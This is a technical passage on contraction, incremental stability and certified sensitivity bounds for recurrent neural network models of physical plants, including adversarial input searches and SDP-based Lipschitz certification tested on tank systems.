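The definition of contraction covers only runs with the same input, so *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a paper on robot control, defines the incremental gain separately. The system $x(t+1)=0.5x(t)+u(t)^2$ is contracting, but near $u=1{,}000$ an input change of 0.001 shifts the next state by 2, and the shift grows with $u$. To rule out such systems, we can also assume that an input change of size 1 moves the next state by at most some number $L$. *Continuous-Time Stochastic Contraction Induced by Common White Noise* (2026) makes a similar assumption to derive δISS for contracting systems with noise.

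With this assumption, contraction gives a finite gain, and the proof is short. Turn one input signal into the other by replacing one sample at a time. Replacing the sample at time $s$ shifts the next state by at most $L|\delta u(s)|$. From then on the old and new versions have the same input, so at time $t$ at most $KL\alpha^{t-1-s}|\delta u(s)|$ of the shift remains. The contributions of all the samples form a geometric series. If a state change of size 1 moves the output by at most $c$, and the input acts on the output only through the state, this gives

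$$\gamma\le\frac{cKL}{1-\alpha}.$$

For the linear plant of the previous section, with coefficient 0.99, the formula gives $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$. For the model with coefficient 0.999, it gives 10. Both systems are contracting, and both values are the exact gains. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, prove that every contracting model in their class of networks has a finite gain. That gain can still be ten times the plant's, as in this linear example.

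A contracting system can also have an unbounded state. In another example from Tran and colleagues, $x(t+1)=0.5x(t)-t/2-1$, any two runs approach each other exponentially while both go to minus infinity. A finite gain does not imply contraction either, because the gain is a comparison of runs from the same starting state. The system $x(t+1)=1.1x(t)$ with output $y(t)=x(t)+u(t)$ has a gain of 1, but any error in its starting state grows by 10 percent per step.

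### Why one stable rest point is not enough

For a linear system, the difference between two runs with the same input obeys the same equation as the state without input. If the state returns to rest without input, all runs with the same input therefore converge. This does not follow for nonlinear systems. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* gives the example of a double pendulum, whose energy keeps its motion bounded but which moves chaotically after a large initial swing.

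Without input, the system $x(t+1)=\tanh(2u(t)x(t))$ reaches its rest point at 0 in a single step from any starting state, which is as stable as a rest point can be. But with an input of 1, it has two other stable rest points and an infinite gain. An engineer who tests a model only by letting it settle without input would not find this fault. A simulation model is meant to respond to untried inputs, which can take the state far from the rest point, so the guarantee has to cover all runs under all permitted inputs.

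Even if all runs converge to one common trajectory, two of them can first move far apart. Tran and colleagues construct a system in the plane in which each run's distance to a circling point halves at every step, while its direction from that point turns by an angle that depends on the distance. Two runs that begin 3.14 apart, at distances of 100 and 103.14 from the circling point, are about 102 apart one step later because they have turned to opposite sides of it. On a bounded region that no run leaves, convergence to a common trajectory does imply incremental stability, which limits how far apart two runs can move based on their initial separation, provided the equations are reasonably smooth.

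A stable plant doesn't guarantee a stable model either. In *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025) modelled an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles. They argue that a limited change in the heat supplied to such a plant changes its temperature by a limited amount, and that the model should behave the same way. They require the network to be ISS, but their physical argument is about changes, so it would justify the stronger requirement of δISS.

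### Two lower bounds on the model's error

Write $P(u)$ for the plant's output signal, $S(u)$ for the model's, and $e(u)=\|S(u)-P(u)\|$ for the model's error at the input $u$. Let $G$ be the plant's gain. Now change the input from $u$ to $\tilde u$, a change of size $d$, and suppose that the model's output moves by $D$. One can get from $S(u)$ to $S(\tilde u)$ by way of $P(u)$ and $P(\tilde u)$, so the triangle inequality gives

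$$D\le e(u)+\|P(u)-P(\tilde u)\|+e(\tilde u)\le e(u)+Gd+e(\tilde u).$$

The two errors therefore add up to at least $D-Gd$, and the larger one satisfies

$$\max\{e(u),e(\tilde u)\}\ge\frac{D-Gd}{2}.$$

In the linear example, $G=1$, and a long-lasting constant change in the input moves the model's output by nearly $D=10d$. The model's error is therefore at least about $4.5d$ at one of the two inputs. If the inputs are $-d/2$ and $+d/2$, both errors are about $4.5d$. If one input is zero, the model is exact there and its error at the other is about $9d$.

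This inequality applies even though nobody has measured the plant's response to the perturbed input. The engineer gets $D$ and $d$ from a search on the model alone and needs only an upper limit on $G$. If the error at the normal input is known from a record, the result is sharper, because $e(\tilde u)\ge D-Gd-e(u)$. Suppose that, with all signals measured by root sum of squares, the chain of carts has a gain of at most 0.5 metres per newton, and a search finds a force change of size 2 newtons that shifts the predicted position by 4 metres. The real shift is at most 1 metre. If the model's error on the recorded signal was 0.5 metres, its error on the changed signal is at least 2.5 metres.

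A model that is too sensitive must be wrong, but its error can be tiny. For example, suppose a plant without memory, $y=u$, is modeled as $y=u+0.01\sin(1000u)$. The model's slope reaches 11, but its error never exceeds 0.01. A high gain at very small input changes can therefore be harmless, so a reported gain should come with the size of the perturbation that produced it.

The same argument with the plant and model exchanged covers models that react too little. Let $g$ be the model's gain, and suppose it is below $G$. Choose two inputs a distance $d$ apart for which the plant's output changes by nearly $Gd$. The model's output changes by at most $gd$, so at one of these inputs its error is at least a value that approaches

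$$\frac{(G-g)\,d}{2}.$$

If the plant has a gain of 1 and a designer limits the model's gain to 0.5, the unavoidable error is $0.25d$, where $d$ is the size of the input change at which the plant reaches its gain. A low limit therefore causes little error if the plant is steep only over very small changes, but much more if a large, slow change of input produces the full gain.

A model with the same gain as the plant passes both tests, but it can still be wrong. For example, the model $y=-u$ has the same gain as the plant $y=u$, but its output has the opposite sign.

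The upper limit on $G$ is hard to obtain because experiments give only lower limits. If changing the inlet flow by 1 moved the level by 3, the gain is at least 3, but an untried signal may reveal a higher gain. An upper limit has to come from physical reasoning or assumptions about how the plant behaves between the measured points. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) addresses the related task of proving δISS for a plant whose equations are unknown. It uses a function of two states that acts as a distance between two runs and shrinks over time, apart from a term that depends on the difference between their inputs. If such a function exists, the plant is δISS.

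### From a safety margin to an acceptable gain

The two error bounds apply when the plant's input itself changes. When only the measurement of that input is corrupted, even a perfect model can be wrong by up to $Gd$, because it computes the correct response to a signal the plant never received. For an imperfect model with gain $g$, the error is at most $e(u)+gd$.

Lowering $g$, as this formula suggests, can increase the model's worst error. For the plant $y=u$, with inputs between −1 and 1 and a sensor that may be off by 0.1, a perfect model has an error of at most 0.1. A model that outputs 0.9 times its input has a lower gain, but its error can reach 0.19, of which 0.1 comes from the scaling and 0.09 from the sensor. Scaling the whole response down reduces the worst error only if the sensor's error is larger than the signal's normal variation.

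An acceptable gain follows from the output error that the application can tolerate. If this margin is $m$ and the model's error on correct inputs is at most $e_0$, corrupted measurements of size $d$ are harmless as long as

$$g\le\frac{m-e_0}{d}.$$

Suppose a tank's estimated level must be within 5 centimetres of the true level, the model's own error is at most 1 centimetre, and the flow meter is accurate to 0.2 litres per second. The model's gain may then be at most 20 centimetres per litre per second.

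Now suppose the tank's own gain is 50 in the same units. Flow meter error can then put even a perfect model off by 10 centimetres, which is twice the margin. Limiting the model's gain to 20 would fix this, but the model would underestimate real changes in the level. If a real flow change of 0.5 litres per second moves the level by 25 centimetres, the model's output moves by at most 10, so its error at one of the two flows is at least 7.5 centimetres. No choice of $g$ satisfies both requirements. The engineer has to buy a flow meter accurate to 0.08 litres per second, find a way to tolerate larger errors, or measure the level as well.

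The calculation is valid only if the gain and the perturbation use the same measure of size. A flow meter's accuracy limits the peak of the perturbation, so the tank example needs the peak gain, which is the largest ratio of the peak output change to the peak input change. δISS also uses peaks, but most papers on robust networks report a gain based on the root sum of squares. The two gains are equal for the linear examples with coefficients 0.99 and 0.999, but they differ in general.

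Boyd and Doyle (1987) point out in *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* that a linear system can have a small response at every frequency and still greatly amplify peaks. They also prove that the peak gain of a system with $n$ states is at most $2n+1$ times its largest frequency response. The oscillating system of the previous section has two states and a gain of 5.2 by root sum of squares, so its peak gain is at most 26. The actual value is about 6.6, which is the sum of the absolute values of the response to a single pulse of height 1. The worst input is a square wave that switches sign in time with the oscillation. The sum has infinitely many terms, but *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (1992) bounds the remainder after any number of terms, so one can compute the peak gain to any accuracy.

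No such factor is available for a general nonlinear network, and the general conversion multiplies the gain by the square root of the record's length. For the oscillating system and a record of 1,600 samples, this would give 208 instead of 6.6. A certified bound in the wrong measure can therefore be correct but too large to be useful for setting a margin.

### Plants that a contracting model cannot match

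Some plants have no finite gain, or their past has a lasting effect on their output. In a tank with a fixed outflow, the level is a running total of the inflow. Megretski (2004) writes the output of such an integrator as the accumulated input plus an arbitrary constant, which represents the starting state. An error in this constant never fades, and an input offset of $d$ shifts the level by $Nd$ after $N$ steps. Over 1,000 steps, the plant's peak gain is therefore 1,000. For two inputs that differ by a constant $d$, the plant's outputs end up $1{,}000d$ apart, but those of a model with a peak gain of 100 can differ by at most $100d$, so the model's error is at least $450d$ for one of the inputs. The network can instead predict only the change in level, with the changes added up outside it, but then the prediction errors also accumulate.

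Bistable plants can rest in two different states under the same input. A burner, for example, may be lit or extinguished at the same fuel flow. Bonassi and colleagues note that a δISS system settles to a single rest point for each constant input. If the plant settles at 0 or at 10 depending on what happened earlier, a δISS model settles at the same value in both cases, so its error is at least 5 in one of them, however much data it is trained on.

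In a chaotic plant, nearby states separate exponentially until they are as far apart as the motion allows. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1 per step, an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 138 steps. Even a model with perfect equations would eventually diverge from the plant's trajectory, so short forecasts and long-run averages are better tests of a model than long simulated trajectories. A contracting model would be less sensitive but would misrepresent the plant's behaviour.

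A self-sustained oscillation also conflicts with contraction, though less severely. Two runs on the same cycle at different phases stay apart forever, whereas contraction requires them to converge. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* cites earlier work on "transverse contracting" models, in which runs must converge to the cycle but may stay out of phase.

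Other plants, such as a pendulum held upright, are unstable unless a controller acts on them. Records of these plants look stable because the controller was running. A stable model might fit such records, but it would predict that the pendulum stays up when the controller is off. The same tutorial refers to a method for learning stabilizable models, which may be unstable on their own as long as some feedback can make their runs converge. An engineer can also model the plant and the controller together, with the controller's target as the input. The combination is stable, so a contracting model can be appropriate, but the model describes the plant only with that controller.

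Revay, Wang and Manchester note that their condition can also allow a network to expand slowly instead of contracting. This suits only short simulations, because even slow growth compounds.

### Stability in a region and limits by frequency

A plant is often unstable or bistable only outside its operating range. *Decentralised model predictive control of recurrent neural network models* (2026) defines δISS with respect to a set of states and a set of inputs. The δISS inequality then needs to hold only inside these sets, but no input in the input set may drive the state out of the state set.

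The bistable network $x(t+1)=\tanh(2x(t)+u(t))$ has an infinite gain overall, but its gain is small when the state starts between 0.8 and 1 and the input stays within ±0.1. The argument of tanh is then at least 1.5, so the next state is at least 0.90 and stays in the range. The slope of tanh is at most about 0.18, so each step shrinks a state difference to at most 0.36 of its size, and the formula $cKL/(1-\alpha)$ gives a gain of at most $0.18/(1-0.36)\approx0.28$. A similar region surrounds the other rest point, so the model can keep both rest points and still have a small gain near each. The guarantee holds only for the permitted inputs, since a lasting input of −1 moves the state from one rest point to the other. Controllers can use such regional guarantees if they keep the state and the input within these ranges.

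Another remedy limits the gain differently at different frequencies. The plant with coefficient 0.99 reacts so weakly to a sine with a period of 20 samples that a single limit of 1, its gain for slow inputs, would allow a model to react thirty times too strongly to that sine. Revay, Wang and Manchester avoid this by placing a contracting network $R$ with gain $\gamma$ between two linear filters:

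$$y=W_1^{-1}R(W_2u),\qquad \|W_1(y_a-y_b)\|\le\gamma\,\|W_2(u_a-u_b)\|.$$

If both filters are stable and $W_1$ has a stable inverse, the whole model is contracting. If an engineer omits $W_1$, uses the 0.99 plant's lag as $W_2$, and sets $\gamma=1.5$, the model may amplify slow input changes by a factor of up to 1.5, but it can pass on only about 5 percent of a change with a period of 20 samples.

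For corrupted measurements, this works better than reducing the gain everywhere, because the model still follows slow, real changes while suppressing fast noise. It doesn't help against sensor drift, which is as slow as the signals the model has to follow.

### Correcting the model with measurements

If the plant itself doesn't forget its starting state, a model that runs on inputs alone has no way to recover from a wrong start. Measurements of the output can supply the missing information. An observer is a model that uses them, together with the inputs, to estimate the plant's state:

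$$\hat x(t+1)=f_o\big(\hat x(t),u(t),y(t)\big).$$

For the tank with a fixed outflow, a possible observer is $\hat x(t+1)=\hat x(t)+u(t)+0.1\,(y(t)-\hat x(t))$, where $y$ is the measured level. The observer multiplies its old estimate by 0.9, so it is contracting even though the tank is not. A flow-meter offset of 0.01 eventually shifts the estimate by 0.1, whereas the shift would keep growing in a simulation that uses only the inputs.

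Revay, Wang and Manchester state two conditions under which such an observer works for nonlinear plants. It must be contracting, and whenever its estimate equals the true state, its next estimate must equal the next true state. The second condition makes the plant's actual trajectory one of the observer's possible runs. Since all runs of a contracting system with the same inputs and measurements converge, the estimate converges to the true state from any start. A trained observer meets the second condition only approximately. If its one-step error is at most $\rho$, the final error is at most

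$$\frac{2\rho}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $P$ used to prove contraction. With $\rho=0.001$, $\alpha=0.99$ and $\kappa=1$, the limit is 0.2, so slow contraction can turn a good one-step fit into a rather loose guarantee.

One test of the idea used a simulated reaction-diffusion equation, a type that appears in models of combustion. A quantity $\xi$ spreads along a line and also reacts locally at the rate $\tfrac12\xi(1-\xi)(\xi-\tfrac12)$. Without diffusion, this reaction is bistable, since values above one half go to 1 and values below it go to 0. The observer had to estimate the values at 51 points from the values at the two ends of the line, which varied randomly over time, and one measurement from the middle. The training data came from 100,000 simulated time steps, and training minimized the one-step prediction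 error within a class of networks that are contracting for any weights.

In the test, the process started at 1 everywhere and the observer at 0. The observer's error quickly fell to nearly zero. A second simulation used the exact equations and the same boundary values, and also started at 0, but received no measurement. It did not converge to the true state. The contracting network did better because it could use the measurement.

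The paper presents the failed simulation as a sign that the process is not contracting, but this does not fit its printed equation. On a line of length 1 with the stated diffusion, any two solutions with the same values at the ends of the line approach each other quickly, because diffusion is much stronger than the reaction. The simulation probably used a different scale or covered only a short time. The comparison still illustrates how an observer recovers from a wrong initial state, but it is weak evidence about unstable plants.

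The convergence proof also assumes no disturbances and exact measurements. Measurements are an additional input to the observer, so corrupting them changes the estimate. In the tank example, a constant error in the level sensor eventually appears in the estimate at its full size.

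## Searching for the worst input and proving a limit on its effect

An engineer can show that a model is too sensitive by searching for a single input change that moves the model's output further than the plant's output could move. Showing that corrupted measurements are harmless requires proving a limit on the effect of every permitted change. For linear models, one calculation finds the worst change and proves the limit.

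### The worst perturbation of a linear model

Around a given trajectory, a matrix $H$ maps small input changes to output changes. Its largest singular value is the largest amplification of any small perturbation, and the corresponding right singular vector gives the direction of the worst perturbation. For a linear model, $H$ is the same for every normal signal, and $\Delta y=H\delta$ holds for an input change $\delta$ of any size.

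The power method finds this vector by starting with a random $\delta$, multiplying it by $H^\top H$, scaling the result to length 1 and repeating. The part of $\delta$ along the top singular vector grows fastest, so after enough rounds $\delta$ lies almost entirely along that vector. For a model with one input and one output, multiplying by $H^\top$ means reversing the signal in time, running the model on it from rest and reversing the output. One can therefore find the worst perturbation by running the model, without writing down $H$.

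The largest amplification depends on the length of the record. The table gives it for the linear plant and the slightly wrong model from the earlier example.

| Coefficient of $x$ | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (the plant) | 0.44 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 4.4 | 10 |

Over 100 samples, the two systems look similar even under their worst perturbations. Even an exhaustive search underestimates the gain if the records are shorter than the model's memory.

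### Gradient search through time

In a recurrent network, the effect of a perturbation also depends on the normal signal, so the search has to find both. It goes as follows:

1. Choose a random input signal $u$ and a small random perturbation $\delta$. The perturbation can't be zero, because the ratio in the next step would be 0/0.
2. Run the network on $u$ and on $u+\delta$ from the same starting state, and compute the ratio $R=\|\Delta y\|/\|\delta\|$.
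3. Compute the derivative of $R$ with respect to every sample of both signals, by the same backward pass through the time steps that training uses for the weights.
4. Move both signals a little in the direction that increases $R$, and return to step 2.
5. When $R$ stops rising, start again from new random signals. Keep the largest ratio from all the runs.

This is closely related to the power method. The derivative with respect to the perturbation is

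$$\nabla_\delta\ln R=\frac{G^\top\Delta y}{\|\Delta y\|^2}-\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|^2},$$

where $G$ is the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs at $u+\delta$. It vanishes when $G^\top\Delta y=R^2\delta$. For small perturbations $\Delta y\approx G\delta$, so this is the condition for a singular vector of $G$. The other half of the search moves $u$ towards signals where the largest singular value is higher.

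To find an adversarial example for a given normal signal, the search keeps $u$ unchanged and directly increases $\|\Delta y\|$ while keeping $\delta$ within the limit $\varepsilon$. Whenever a step takes $\delta$ outside the permitted set, the search replaces $\delta$ with the nearest permitted signal, which is called projection. If the limit applies to the root sum of squares, projection scales $\delta$ back to length $\varepsilon$. If it applies to the peak, projection clips each sample to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.

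The search can get stuck in a local maximum. Take the network $x(t+1)=\tanh(2x(t)+u(t))$ at rest near +0.96 with zero input, with perturbations limited to a peak of 0.6. If the random starting perturbation is positive everywhere, every gradient step pushes it further up, until all samples sit at +0.6. This moves the output by only 0.03, because tanh is nearly flat there. A starting perturbation that is negative everywhere leads to −0.6, which sends the state to the other rest point and moves the output by 1.9. Each result is a maximum among nearby perturbations, and nothing in the first run indicates that it missed an effect sixty times as large. Restarts make this mistake less likely but can't rule it out.

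Any ratio that a search finds is therefore a lower bound on the gain, because the network may amplify some other perturbation more. A ratio above the plant's gain means the model is wrong somewhere, but finding only small ratios means either that the model is insensitive or that the search was poor. Brau and colleagues describe how often researchers have misjudged which is true. Many proposed defences withstood the attacks known at the time but later failed against stronger or better-tuned ones.

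### The attack as a control problem

An attacker can also treat the search as an optimal control problem. The perturbation is the control signal, the network is the system, and the goal is to steer the output as far off course as possible with limited effort. The methods engineers use to steer plants then apply to attacks.

Chen and Zhu (2019), in *State Attack on Autoregressive Models*, worked this out for a linear forecaster, which predicts the next value of a series from a weighted sum of recent ones. The attacker adds a push $u_t$ to the noise that drives the series and wants the forecasts to follow a chosen target. The cost to be minimized is

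$$\text{(weighted squared distance of the forecasts from the target)}+\lambda\sum_t u_t^2.$$

The constant $\lambda$ penalizes the size of the perturbation, so a higher $\lambda$ gives a smaller one. The weights determine which forecasts matter to the attacker, whether one forecast, all forecasts of one particular day, or every forecast for the following day.

When the series follows a linear equation, one can solve this problem exactly by working backward from the last step, after which the remaining cost is zero. If the remaining cost after a step is a quadratic function of the state, the best push at that step minimizes another quadratic function, so it is a linear function of the current state plus a constant. The remaining cost before that step is then also quadratic, so repeating the calculation back to the start gives a rule for every step. This is the linear quadratic regulator, a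 standard method for steering linear systems. For nonlinear series, Chen and Zhu propose approximations, including MPC.

Their attack differs from an adversarial example in two ways. It pulls the forecast towards a target, which is easier than pushing it as far as possible in any direction. It also makes a real change to the input series, so the forecast may reach the attacker's target and still be a fair forecast of the altered series. A successful attack therefore does not prove that the forecaster is wrong.

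Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived a simpler rule for networks that classify sequences. They choose a function $V$ of the hidden state that falls while the network is heading for the correct class. At each step, the attacker computes how each input entry affects $V$ and shifts that entry by a fixed amount in the direction that raises $V$. The work per step is constant, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. In one example, a GRU with two hidden states classified sine waves as slow or fast. A perturbation of size 0.15 turned a correct answer with more than 95 percent confidence into a wrong one with more than 99 percent confidence.

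For a plant model, $V$ could be the distance between the attacked output and the output of an unattacked copy run alongside it. The rule would still account only for the input's immediate effect on $V$. If an input takes two steps to reach the output, that immediate effect is zero, and the rule gives no direction for choosing the input.

Deka and colleagues also bound how far the attacked and unattacked states can separate. In this bound, the derivatives with respect to the state appear in an exponential, while those with respect to the input appear only as a factor. The researchers conclude that the recurrent weights are more critical than the input weights, which is consistent with the product of Jacobians described earlier.

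They also give a condition under which two runs of a tanh network keep moving apart even after the perturbation stops. They require it to hold for all hidden states between −1 and 1, which is impossible for any tanh network because two states in that range can't separate exponentially forever. The condition can hold in part of the range, such as near 0 in the network with the factor 2, and there it explains why a tiny perturbation is enough.

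### Attackers who cannot see the future

The gradient search uses the whole input record to choose even the first sample of the perturbation. Someone tampering with a live signal can't do this. Both control-based attacks above avoid the problem because each sample of their perturbations depends only on what has happened so far.

In *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (2022), Joe, Shin and Hamm compared four attacks to measure how much less effective an attacker is without knowledge of future inputs. The greedy attack uses only the error at the current step. The clairvoyant attack uses all future inputs, so it serves as an ideal that no real attacker can reach. The predictive attack trains a second recurrent network to forecast the next inputs, plans perturbations for the current step and several future ones, applies the first and then plans again, as in MPC but with the attacker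 in place of the controller. The fourth attack fills in the future with input samples drawn at random from past data.

All four attacks use projected gradient steps with a limit on each input sample, and clip the perturbed input to its valid range. For the four of the six tasks that involved classification, the attacker's score was the share of time steps at which the network gave the attacker's chosen label. At the largest perturbation size, the predictive attack averaged 98 percent of the clairvoyant attack's score and 138 percent of the greedy attack's. The attack with random futures reached 93 percent of the predictive attack's score. Most of the advantage over the greedy attack therefore came from taking the hidden state into account, and accurate forecasts of the input added little.

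One of the two regression tasks was to predict steering angles from camera images. In one comparison, the mean squared distance from the attacker's target was 0.35 for the predictive attack and 0.41 for the greedy one. When the experimenters mixed 40 percent noise into the forecasts, the predictive attack's distance rose to 0.37. Planning ahead helped less here than in most of the classification tasks. The predictive attack was too slow for real use because it needed about 0.25 seconds per image, while new images arrive about every 0.03 seconds.

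For a linear model, an attacker loses nothing by not knowing the future inputs, because the effect of a perturbation doesn't depend on the normal signal. Not knowing them matters only to the extent that they change the network's Jacobians. This limit on the attacker's knowledge is also wrong for a safety guarantee, because sensor drift can by chance resemble a perturbation that only an attacker who knew the future inputs could have chosen.

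### Perturbations that a plant allows

A search that limits only the size of the change to the input may return a signal that could never occur. The other limits that apply depend on whether the plant also receives the change.

A real input change has to pass through an actuator. A valve can't open beyond 100 percent or deliver a negative flow, and a rudder turns only so many degrees per second. Rate limits can greatly weaken the worst case. The oscillating system described earlier moves by up to 6.6 in response to a square wave of height 1 that switches in time with its swings. If the input can change by at most 0.1 per sample, the largest wave around zero with the same period of 16 samples is a triangle wave of height 0.4, which moves the output by only about 1.7. A rate limit protects a slow plant less, because the worst input for such a plant is a nearly constant offset, which takes only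 a few steps to build up.

A corrupted measurement doesn't pass through the actuator, so these rate limits don't apply to it. A reading of the rudder angle can jump by two degrees in one sample even though the rudder can't. The limits on the size of the corruption depend on the sensor's noise level, its accuracy, and how much drift can build up between calibrations. They differ between channels, since a flow meter and a thermometer rarely have the same relative accuracy.

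Most of these limits are easy to add to the search. Limits on peaks, rates and total size each define a convex set, and the search can project onto their intersection. For an actuator, one can instead search over commands and pass each one through a model of the actuator, so that every signal tried is physically possible.

Physics may also link several inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020), an early test of such attacks on forecasting networks, uses inputs that include a household's power consumption, voltage and current. The power can't exceed the product of voltage and current, but perturbing each input separately can violate this limit. An operator who checks for violations could notice the attack.

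Mode and Hoque borrowed two methods from image recognition. One moves every sample by 0.2 in the direction of the gradient's sign, in a single step. The other takes 200 small steps and limits the total change in each sample to 0.2. They tried both on a convolutional network, an LSTM and a GRU. On the household data, the single step raised the root mean square error by 11 to 19.9 percent and the iterative method raised it by 21.7 to 25.9 percent. On the price of Google stock, the increases were 12.9 to 16 percent for the single step and 27.2 to 35.2 percent for the iterative method. Perturbations made for one network also raised the errors of the others, though usually by less.

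These figures compare attacked data only with clean data, so they don't separate the effect of a well-chosen direction from the effect of any disturbance of that size. Their main value is historical, as an early sign that attacks on image classifiers also work on networks that predict numbers.

### From a search to a proof

A certified bound has to cover all pairs of input signals, including those a search would miss. The crudest method multiplies the norms of all the weight matrices that the signal passes through, since tanh never enlarges a difference. Brau and colleagues note that the resulting bound is typically far too high. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ has norm 2, so two steps with it give a bound of 4, although the two steps reduce every difference to zero. Exact verification is possible in principle for networks with piecewise linear activations,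 but it is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that stays fast for large networks.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, a useful compromise for networks without memory. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) extended it to recurrent networks as RNN-SDP. The method replaces each tanh with a simple inequality that every tanh satisfies, then proves the bound for any functions that satisfy these inequalities.

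It starts by unrolling the network over $N$ steps, so that each time step becomes one layer of a long feedforward network with the same weights in every layer. Take the plain network

$$x(t+1)=\tanh(Ax(t)+Bu(t)+b),\qquad y(t)=Cx(t),$$

and compare two runs. Write $\Delta x(t)$ and $\Delta u(t)$ for the differences in state and input. Before the tanh, the runs differ by $p_t=A\Delta x(t)+B\Delta u(t)$, and after it they differ by $q_t=\Delta x(t+1)$. The bias $b$ cancels.

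The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1. For neuron $i$ at step $t$, the difference after the tanh therefore has the same sign as the difference before it and is no larger. A single quadratic inequality expresses both facts:

$$q_{t,i}\,(p_{t,i}-q_{t,i})\ge0.$$

Each neuron has one such inequality at each time step. Multiplying each inequality by a weight $\lambda_{t,i}\ge0$ and adding them gives a sum that is still nonnegative for any two runs of the network.

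The aim is to show that the final outputs differ by at most $L$ times the combined difference in inputs and starting states. With $\rho=L^2$, this means

$$|C\Delta x(N)|^2\le\rho\Big(|\Delta x(0)|^2+\sum_{t<N}|\Delta u(t)|^2\Big).$$

It is enough to find weights for which

$$|C\Delta x(N)|^2-\rho\Big(|\Delta x(0)|^2+\sum_{t<N}|\Delta u(t)|^2\Big)+\sum_{t,i}\lambda_{t,i}\,q_{t,i}(p_{t,i}-q_{t,i})\le0$$

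for all possible values of the differences, whether or not two real runs could produce them. For real runs the last sum is at least zero, so the rest must be at most zero, which is the desired bound.

The left side is a quadratic function of the differences, and it is never positive if its matrix has no positive eigenvalues. This matrix depends linearly on $\rho$ and the weights. Minimizing $\rho$ under this condition is therefore a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem, so the solver can't get stuck in a local optimum. The square root of the smallest $\rho$ is the certified bound. Because solvers round numbers, a strict proof also has to check the eigenvalues at the values the solver returned.

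A network with one neuron shows how the pieces fit together. For $x(1)=\tanh(0.5x(0)+u(0))$ with $y=x$, choose the weight $\lambda=2$. Then

$$q^2+2q(p-q)=p^2-(p-q)^2\le p^2.$$

Since $p=0.5\Delta x(0)+\Delta u(0)$, $p^2$ is at most $1.25$ times $|\Delta x(0)|^2+|\Delta u(0)|^2$. So $\rho=1.25$ is enough, and $L\approx1.12$. This bound is exact, because the slope of tanh is 1 near 0 and small differences in the worst direction grow by this factor. For the norm-2 matrix in the earlier example, the method gives the correct value of 0 after two steps, whereas the product of norms gives 4.

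### Cost and looseness

With $n$ hidden states and $m$ inputs, the matrix has $mN+n(N+1)$ rows. Over 100 steps, a network with 10 hidden states and 3 inputs gives 1,310 rows and 1,000 weights to optimize. Each bound holds for the output at only one time, so Hamelbeck and Schiffer solve the problem once for each length from 1 to $N$ and take the largest result to cover every output in a record.

Computing time rises steeply with network size. For networks with one hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues report 5 seconds for 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000. They handled a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into pieces of five layers and multiplying the bounds of the pieces. The product is a valid but looser bound. A recurrent network receives a new input at every step, so one would also have to add up the contributions of the pieces.

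The looseness comes from the slopes. The inequalities let every neuron at every step have any slope between 0 and 1, independently of all the others. In a real run the slopes depend on each other. For example, in

$$y=\tanh(u+3)+\tanh(u-3),$$

the first term is steep only near $u=-3$ and the second only near $u=3$. The true slope never rises noticeably above 1, but the SDP bound is 2, because the inequalities don't exclude that both terms are steep at once. Recurrent networks offer many such combinations, and longer records offer more of them.

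Hamelbeck and Schiffer tried to reduce this looseness by using known limits on the inputs. If the inputs stay between −1 and 1, one can compute a range for the argument of each tanh, then a range for the next state, and so on through all the time steps. The range of the argument gives a narrower range for the slope. For instance, an argument between 1 and 2 gives slopes between 0.07 and 0.42. But if the range contains 0, the largest slope is still 1 and only the smallest changes, which helps much less.

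### A test on three tanks

To test how loose the bounds are in practice, Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 recurrent networks on a simulated system of three tanks. Water leaves each tank at a rate proportional to the square root of the tank's water level and flows into the next. The networks had to reproduce the levels from the inflows. Hamelbeck and Schiffer used 70 percent of 1,000 sequences for training, each with 100 one-second steps. A penalty in the training loss kept the norm of the recurrent weight matrix below 1, so that a bound exists for sequences of any length.

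They then estimated the constant $L$ for each length from 1 to 100 in three ways. The first tested 10 million random input sequences with random perturbations. The second used gradient search to adjust both the input and the perturbation, with five random starts. These two methods give lower bounds on $L$. The third, RNN-SDP, gives an upper bound.

For one-step sequences, the certified bound was on average less than 1 percent above the value from the gradient search across the 100 networks. The true constant lies between the two, so both are nearly exact. The slope argument suggests that this case is easy because the whole starting state can be chosen as well as the inputs, which gives enough freedom to make all the neurons steep at once. In later steps, three inflows have to drive all the neurons.

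For long sequences, the certified bound settled at about 30 percent above the search result. Hamelbeck and Schiffer think the gap is probably there because the bound is loose, not because the search missed the worst case. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't confirm it, because a search with five restarts can miss the worst case. The true constant could lie anywhere in the gap.

Whether a gap of 30 percent matters depends on the application's limit. Suppose the search finds 1.0 and the certified bound is 1.3. The model passes if the application tolerates a constant of 1.5 and fails if it tolerates only 0.8. If the limit is 1.2, these results don't settle whether the model passes, and the engineer needs a better search, a tighter proof or a less sensitive model.

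The input limits lowered the certified bound by only 1.1 percent on average: 0.8 percent for short sequences and a little more for long ones. Hamelbeck and Schiffer take this to mean that the most sensitive inputs already lie between −1 and 1, where tanh is steepest. They conclude that the small gain isn't worth giving up a bound that holds for all inputs.

### Errors in the starting state

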